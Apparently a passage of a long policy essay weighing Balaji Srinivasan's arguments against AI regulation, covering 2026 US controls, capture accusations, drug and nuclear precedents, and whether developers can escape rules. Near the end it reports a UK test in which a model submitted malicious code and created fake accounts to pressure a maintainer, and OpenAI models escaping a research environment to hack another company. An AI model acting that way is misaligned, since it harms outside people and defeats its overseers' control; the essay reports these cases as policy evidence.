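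The most forceful controls came from Trump. On 27 February 2026 he told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, accusing the company of trying to impose its terms of service on the Department of War. On 2 June he signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme in which companies would let security officials examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other partners. The order expressly ruled out a licensing requirement. The export controls on Anthropic's models lasted from 12 June to 30 June. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT 5.6 in June at the government's request.

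Dean Ball, who had worked on Trump's original AI policy, called the result a licensing system in all but name, and a bad one, because nobody knew what a company had to do to get a licence, including, he thought, the administration. This is close to the "software FDA" that Srinivasan forecast, except that the FDA publishes its requirements.

The origins of the June controls fit his theory less well, because they can be explained without newspapers, universities or trade unions. Lambert (2026) reports in *Welcome to the AGI era of AI governance* that Amazon, Anthropic's largest financial and technology partner, alerted the White House to the risk. The immediate worry was a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, which Lambert considers a legitimate but very narrow concern. He thinks the White House overreacted, partly out of political hostility to Anthropic. He also blames Anthropic's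 own warnings, and suspects the government would have waited another six to twelve months without them.

In Srinivasan's defense, security officials are permanent bureaucrats, whom he includes in the Paper Belt, and they got the power to review models. But the National Security Agency was finding Anthropic's models useful at the time, and the White House had its own quarrel with the company. The episode therefore supports Srinivasan's claim about control but not his account of who wants it. The government was also responding, at least partly, to a real security problem.

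The agreement that followed is even harder to classify. On 29 September Trump and leading AI companies signed a set of voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). Reuters reported that six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, had agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). The state and some of the largest technology companies were writing the terms together. This partly resembles the arrangement Andreessen said he feared, although a duty to hire an auditor does not protect companies from competition.

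Conservatives outside the industry also doubt that technologists are the weaker party. In *The Tech–Trad Alliance*, Ehrett (2026) argues that large technology companies are "in the driver's seat" of Trump's coalition and have misled social conservatives. David Sacks held more than 430 investments in cryptocurrency and AI companies while advising Trump on both, according to *New York Times* reporting summarised by Gizmodo. Sacks called the story a hoax. The June controls suggest that even this access did not let investors decide what the government would do.

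### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks attributes the demand for rules to regulatory capture. He accuses Anthropic of using fear of AI to obtain strict regulation that only it can easily comply with, which would eliminate startups and open-source competitors. The argument resumed in August 2026, after the investor Gavin Baker said on the podcast Sacks co-hosts that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had talked of Anthropic becoming the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks said a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that license drivers and are notorious for their queues. He argued that models would wait for approval while China went ahead.

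Amodei replied that everything depends on what a regulation contains. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, Kahn (2026) reports that Amodei said Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with revenue or training costs below a set amount, or cover only the most advanced models. He wanted to leave room for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, while dealing with their particular risks. He also conceded that AI tends to concentrate economic power because it needs so much computation.

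The exemptions are a good answer for small startups. They do less for a company about to catch up with Anthropic, because it would then lose its exemption, or for a developer of open-weight models, who cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. Kahn adds that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules, even if large chains find it easier to comply. But opening a restaurant costs far less than training a leading AI model, and a rule that keeps out one competitor does more damage in a market that has only a handful.

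Sacks would have a stronger case for regulatory capture if the rules had favoured Anthropic, but in 2026 the government told its agencies to drop the company's products and then forced its best models offline. Some campaigners on the left suspect a different kind of capture. In the post *I was Zohran’s campaign manager*, themayadecline (2026), an organiser who ran the New York mayor's general election campaign, dismisses a bill that Anthropic circulated as "milquetoast" and as evidence that the company puts business first. A company can benefit from a weak law as well as a strict one, if the weak law prevents something worse for the company. Judging either accusation requires reading the particular bill and working out who would pay for it.

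Whichever version is right, the culprit is a technology company in San Francisco. Its opponents also have commercial interests. In July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter against restricting open-weight models, and more than 100 companies, including Google and Microsoft, signed it. Nvidia sells chips to people who run such models. This looks like a familiar dispute between competitors about which rules suit them, and Boston's universities and New York's newspapers have little to do with it.

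### Dupes and recruits

Srinivasan could explain all this by treating the engineers as "useful idiots", his 2023 name for safety advocates, or as recruits to the Paper Belt, which is how Chau treats companies. But then no number of engineers could count against the theory. The same is true of voters if he says the press told them what to think.

Others have taken this habit further. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) describes social media accounts that accuse people who warn about AI of serving left-wing or globalist agendas, or of entrenching OpenAI and Anthropic. He argues that industry insiders are promoting the accusations, though he grants that well-funded groups are promoting the warnings too. Funding on both sides is a reason to check what people say, but it doesn't show whether a model is dangerous. Masnick's argument has a similar weakness, because an investor's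 desire for access can explain his silence about a policy as easily as his support for it.

The theory could be tested if Srinivasan made predictions in advance. He might predict that people whose incomes AI threatens will want rules on powerful models more than other people do, and that the resulting rules will protect those incomes. The June controls count against the second prediction because they helped none of the threatened professions, but the first is unresolved. Even the 1,324 AI employees might fit the first prediction if they turned out to be worried about their own jobs, now that AI writes so much code.

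### Both parties against technology

Srinivasan's better reply is that he saw much of this coming. In 2013 he predicted a backlash, the Paper Jam, and more recently he has warned technology executives that both parties might unite against them by 2028. Turner's hostile blog post *2028* passes on the warning and treats it as a great suggestion. In September 2025, on episode 24 of *Uncapped with Jack Altman*, Srinivasan divided politics into the internet, Blue America, Red America and China, and discussed what the show's notes call "unholy alliances that might form".

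He has also explained why Republicans might join in. According to Summify's *Every Major System Is Breaking at the Same Time*, a machine-made summary of his interview with the podcaster Tom Bilyeu, he expects "physical AI" (robots) to disrupt manufacturing and the military, where Republicans are stronger, just as "digital AI" disrupts the professions that lean Democratic. He expects Democrats to regulate more aggressively because they feel the effects sooner.

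This account fits the polls and the behaviour of DeSantis and Bannon much better than the Paper Belt does, but it is a different theory. In it, the people who want AI regulated are a majority of the electorate, with soldiers and factory workers on the same side as the professors, rather than a declining elite using rules to cling to power. A law that such a majority wants is hard to dismiss as the work of a few unelected people. DeSantis and Bannon also broke with Trump over AI before machines had replaced many soldiers or factory workers, so the loss of those jobs can't be what moved them, although the fear of it might be.

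## Whether regulation makes AI safer and whether developers can escape it

Srinivasan expects AI regulation to do more harm than good, even if it is popular, because he thinks that regulators have a bad record, that safety advocates exaggerate the danger, and that developers will move beyond the reach of the rules.

### What regulators did to drugs and nuclear power

Srinivasan's main cautionary examples are the FDA and nuclear power, and the argument about drugs is stronger than he makes it sound. If the FDA approves a harmful drug, the victims are easy to find and officials take the blame. If it delays a good one, the patients who die without it may never learn it existed. Even sincere officials will therefore tend to delay too much, and officials who had to approve AI models would face the same temptation.

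In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure those hidden losses. He studied a 1962 law that made companies prove that a new drug works, and found that entirely new drugs had dropped from about 42 a year before the law to 16 a year after it. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), an admiring summary, reports that he also found the law doubled the cost of developing a drug, did not make ineffective drugs any rarer, and imposed a net cost of $300–400 million a year in sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, but the fall was sudden enough that the law probably explains a good part of it.

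Congress passed that law in response to thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) reports that more than 2,500 babies were born with severe birth defects in Germany and 17 in the United States, where Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had withheld approval. The United States had about three times West Germany's population, so equally wide use might have harmed 8,000 American babies. But Kelsey withheld approval under the older law. FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962* explains that companies already had to show that a drug was safe, and the new law also required proof that it worked. Thalidomide is therefore evidence for checking safety before a product goes on sale. This is consistent with Peltzman's numbers, which are evidence against also requiring proof that a drug works.

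Two drug researchers quoted in the Cato Institute's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* think that even the tests required after 1962 would have missed the risk of birth defects, because laboratories did not commonly use the right strain of rodent and trials were too small. If so, delay protected Americans more than testing did. Kelsey kept asking for more data until reports of deformed babies arrived from Europe. Delay protects people this way only if somebody else uses the product first, and AI companies often release a model in many countries on the same day.

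Delay can also push people towards worse alternatives. Mulligan (2022), in *Peltzman Revisited*, finds that the quick approval of covid vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. He adds that patients waiting for an approved treatment often turn to unsafe or useless ones outside the FDA's control. A rule that held back the leading American models could likewise send users to open-weight models with weaker safeguards.

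The best evidence about timing comes from medical devices. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) compared types of device whose rules the FDA had relaxed with similar types whose rules it had not. Moving a type from the strictest class to the middle one raised patent filings and applications to the FDA by 140–315%, with no significant rise in serious adverse events. Moving a type from the middle class to the lightest one was followed by fewer serious adverse events, partly because companies lost a legal defence and had more reason to fear lawsuits. But these were all established products, and Rogers warns that relaxing the rules early, while engineers are still discovering how a device fails, can increase the risk. The newest AI models are at that early stage. The study also provides a counterexample to Srinivasan's slippery slope, since the FDA loosened these rules itself, although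 it took nearly ten years for contact lenses.

Of Srinivasan's examples, nuclear power seems to fit his account of the Paper Belt best. He told Labenz that construction costs were flat until regulation sent them straight up. He blames the principle that radiation exposure should be as low as reasonably achievable, which he says lets a regulator keep adding safety measures until nuclear power costs as much as everything else. The timing fits his claim, since *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson 2022) dates the sharp growth in requirements to about 1970. Reviews of construction permits averaged 14 months before a 1971 court ruling on environmental assessments, and 40 months for applications that were pending when the ruling came. During the 1970s, liberal states became more likely to intervene in licensing, and more intervention was associated with longer delays.

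Regulation was only one cause of the rising costs, however. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, found that indirect expenses such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings caused 72% of the increase between 1976 and 1987. They also studied the containment building, an airtight shell of steel and concrete around the reactor. The cost of building it more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and they attribute about 30% of the rise to safety staff and inspectors interfering directly with the work. That figure covers only the containment building, and it may understate the effect of the rules, which also contributed to redesigns and low morale. But some of the waste had little to do with safety. Workers surveyed at six plants attributed 27% of their unproductive time to missing materials and tools.

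The slower reviews may also have made reactors somewhat safer. Benson found that a reactor whose operating licence took 1% longer to obtain had 0.4% fewer reported safety incidents a month once it was running, after allowing for its age and design. These incidents were minor, and Benson does not claim to have shown that the longer review prevented them. Even if it did, a full account would have to include deaths from the smoke of coal plants that ran in place of the missing reactors.

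Supporters of regulation prefer to cite aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies every type of airliner before it carries passengers, and American airlines flew from February 2009 to January 2025 without a major fatal crash. Kahn adds the example of cars, and observes that the United States won the Cold War while strictly controlling nuclear material. He also points out that China already has stricter rules than America on labelling AI-generated content, which weakens the claim that regulation would slow down only Americans. These cases show that safety rules need not kill an industry. They are less reassuring about an AI regulator, because AI inspectors have very few accident investigations to learn from, whereas aviation inspectors have decades of them. Even in aviation, the agency let Boeing do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed,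 killing 346 people.

### The charge of total surveillance

In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander disputes some critics' view that any serious limit on AI would require governments to watch everybody's computers. He defends Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to slow AI development together. Under Plan A, AI chip factories, the companies that buy the chips and the data centres that house them would register with the government and accept inspections. The chips would eventually contain software that lets either country halt them.

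Alexander compares this to the American rules for Xanax and Adderall. Their makers and pharmacies also have to register and submit to inspections, which causes paperwork and occasional shortages but has not produced a police state, and a month of Xanax still costs $14. AI chips should be easier to track than drugs because few factories make them. A leading chip, the H100, costs $40,000, so nobody would need a licence for a laptop. Plan A estimates that training one leading model on ordinary devices would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. Alexander adds that the Trump administration imposed identity checks on buyers of some AI chips in January 2026 and that hardly anyone noticed.

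He admits that Plan A has some drawbacks. It would ban the training of new open-weight models after 2030, and it might require a tax on consumer electronics if production grew fast enough.

Alexander's response answers the charge of surveillance but not Srinivasan's complaint, which is about control. The comparison with Xanax fails here because a drug inspector can't make a pill stop working after a patient has bought it. An off switch in every AI chip would let two governments shut down whole data centres, and the American government showed in June 2026 that it would take a model offline with little explanation. Srinivasan says narrow rules grow, and Alexander has the same fear. He worries that a less idealistic government would adopt the parts of Plan A that concentrate power and drop the parts that spread it, such as a duty to publish the research behind each model.

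Better evidence on AI regulation would resemble Rogers's work on devices. Researchers could compare models that outside testers examined before release with similar models released without outside testing, and count the serious incidents and months of delay in each group.

### Many AIs in balance

How much delay is worth accepting depends on how dangerous AI is. Srinivasan writes in *AI is polytheistic, not monotheistic* that "there is no AGI, there are many AGIs". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Many companies in several countries have built models of similar strength, so he expects a balance of power among them. He told Labenz that the fear of a single all-powerful AI draws heavily on the vengeful God of the Bible, and that Indians, who grow up with many gods, find a world of many AIs more natural. He may be right about where the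 fear came from, but its origin doesn't show whether it is justified.

Srinivasan also thinks AIs will continue to depend on people. He prefers the term "amplified intelligence" because a person has to set the goal and check the result. When anyone says that AI could kill people, he asks, "what is the actuator?" He sees only two possibilities, a person acting for the AI or a machine such as a drone. Human followers are unreliable because they have their own interests. If each of n people can either gain or lose from a plan, everyone gains in only one of the 2^n possible outcomes, which is one in 1,024 for ten people. Companies use shares to move their employees towards that outcome, and an AI would need a way to do the same. Drones have no interests, but different owners would hold their private keys, so no single program could command them all.

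His third reason is a conjecture about open weights. In 2023 Labenz described how researchers at FAR AI, a safety organisation, had beaten a superhuman Go program with a strategy that a good human player would easily defeat. Srinivasan suggested that anyone who can download a model's weights can search for similar weaknesses and find "power words" that make the model shut down. If he is right, releasing the weights makes everyone safer.

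Searching for words that stop an AI makes some sense, since outsiders find faults that a developer misses. But the same search helps people who want to remove a model's safeguards. Whoever finds the words also has to get them to the AI at the right moment, and its owner may have retrained it to ignore them. Convincing evidence would be an input that reliably stopped an agent mid-task and still did so after several rounds of retraining.

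Labenz's main objection was that AIs might act independently much sooner than Srinivasan expected. Programmers could already put a language model in a loop, give it a goal and let it plan, act and learn from the results. Lack of skill held these agents back in 2023, but they were improving. He cited a Google DeepMind study of difficult medical cases in which the AI alone made better diagnoses than doctors who had its help, so adding the doctors made the diagnoses worse. He also thought that AIs could endanger people without attacking them. People have driven many species to extinction by taking over their habitat, and an economy run by AIs might gradually leave people without a place in the same way. Srinivasan accepted that AI would cause enormous economic disruption, but he regarded that as the ordinary trouble that follows a new technology.

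The evidence from late 2026 partly supports each of them. Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In cybersecurity the gap was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). Srinivasan can fairly claim to have foreseen that many rivals would be close together.

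But these comparisons cover only models that companies have released. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reports that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones. A balance of power depends on how much more capable those unreleased models are than everyone else's, which outsiders cannot measure. A small lead may also grow. Alexander expects that by default one company will win the race, much as Google won search.

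The events of July 2026 count more heavily against Srinivasan. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, was running a cybersecurity test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often, even though it often said such an attack would be harmful when asked separately. Kahn reports that in the same month OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face.

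Both AIs still depended on people. Staff had set up the tests, and OpenAI was able to pause parts of its training for two weeks afterwards, so an off switch still existed. But an AI that depends on people for electricity can still do things that none of them wanted, and Labenz was worried about that kind of independence. The UK incident also shows that an AI doesn't need a drone or a devoted follower as its actuator, since the model had an internet connection and a stranger to pressure.

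A balance among AIs would also do little to stop a person from misusing one. Labenz asked whether anyone would respond to the danger of a few government virus laboratories by sending a virus-engineering kit to all eight billion people. Srinivasan replied that the governments of the United States and China were the last organisations he would trust with the problem. He had said earlier that the human immune system is very good at fighting new viruses. But covid, which he suspects came out of a laboratory, still killed millions. The threat of losing cities may deter countries with equal armies from attacking each other, but a small group that releases a virus may not care about its own losses.

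Srinivasan's case for many AIs is stronger as an argument about political power. If only one company or government had the best AI, everybody else would depend on its goodwill. David Sacks says of the most advanced AI that "we believe it is too powerful to centralize". That is a good reason to want several strong developers, but the same safety tests can apply to all of them.

Srinivasan concedes that AI may overcome the limits he describes. If agents paid for their own computing and kept working after their owners stopped giving instructions, that would be strong evidence that AI had overcome them. A record of one company's AI catching another company's AI before it did damage would support his view that rivals can keep each other in check.

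### How far anyone can leave

Srinivasan's argument for exit rests on the fact that laws apply only within a country's borders. He told Labenz that a policy binds only the people whom someone with guns is willing to force to obey, and that asking Washington to regulate AI was like asking the Soviet Union to regulate the internet in 1989.

People who want to found a new country still have to live in an existing one. In a review of The Network State for Econlib, Arnold Kling imagined declaring that his house in Silver Spring, Maryland, belonged to "Balaji-land". His neighbours would still expect him to pay for the roads and the playground, and to obey the local laws on alcohol and shops. He argues that a network state is only "an add-on set of norms and rules", like a club, unless the existing government agrees to release its residents. Srinivasan plans to negotiate for recognition, but Kling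 is right that the book contains little explanation of why a government would give up its taxes.

In *We need network societies, not network states*, an essay from the Collective Intelligence Project, Siddarth, Weyl and Slaughter object to the goal itself. "Exit is a necessary right, but it requires something to exit to," they write. They also find the right unequal, because members may leave their old country freely while the founder of the new one can freeze their property. They doubt that many people would put a rule about sugar ahead of their family, work and religion. In the network society they propose, a person belongs to many overlapping communities, and groups that cross borders work out solutions and win enough public support to get governments to negotiate. They suggest funds that match small donations to public projects, and language models that help large populations find where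 they agree.

Their proposal suits AI better than Srinivasan's, because moving abroad can free a developer from a rule but cannot protect anyone from a dangerous model someone else built. But their proposal is slow, and they do not explain what a group should do if governments refuse to listen. Srinivasan's father faced that situation in India, and leaving was the sensible choice for him.

Two of the companies Srinivasan named in 2013 fared very differently in their legal fights. Aereo, which had given each customer a tiny separate antenna to stay within copyright law, lost in the Supreme Court in 2014 and filed for bankruptcy that year. Uber did better, but mostly by getting the law changed, which in Hirschman's terms is voice rather than exit. California's utilities commission had created a legal category for ride-hailing companies a month before Srinivasan's talk, and most other states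 later passed laws of their own. In 2020 Uber and its allies spent about $200 million on a ballot measure to keep California's drivers classed as contractors.

Of the three cases, only bitcoin escaped the law as Srinivasan promised, and only partly. When China banned bitcoin mining in 2021, miners shipped their machines abroad and the network kept running. But most people buy bitcoin through government-licensed exchanges, and in March 2025 Trump ordered the creation of a national reserve from coins the US government had seized.

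Srinivasan's Network School shows that people, at least, can move quickly. Accounts differ on whether Malaysia closed its site over administrative violations or over the accusation that it hosted Israelis. Both may be true, since a government can cite violations to close a site it objects to for another reason, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. The school's memorandum with Kazakhstan shows that it intends to operate there, not that it has a working campus. Whatever the reason for the closure, the school left Malaysia by making an agreement with another government.

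AI developers have much more to move than students do, because they need advanced chips, a great deal of electricity and large data centres, which are easy to detect and hard to relocate. Alexander reports that the largest successful attempt to train a model on scattered computers had reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, and even that used specialised AI chips. He adds that foreign companies always comply when the US government tells them to block American users. The companies that release the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, and recent models of this kind cost more than $100 million each to train. A developer who relies on these companies to escape US regulation depends on the Chinese government, which could tell them to stop releasing models.

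Once a company has published a model's weights, though, the model is more like Bitcoin, because nobody can recall the copies. So a state that wants to control a model has to act before its release, while it is still on chips in a building that inspectors can visit.

Srinivasan's prediction that other countries will build their own AI has stronger support. After the United States cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models in June, the British government began to study what losing American AI would cost, Kahn reports, and Britain is now paying for a £1.1 billion hardware plan and a £500 million national AI fund. More countries may soon be able to offer developers a place to relocate, but each will have its own laws and inspectors. A leading model trained without permission from any government able to cut off its power would clearly prove the larger claim that developers can escape regulation.
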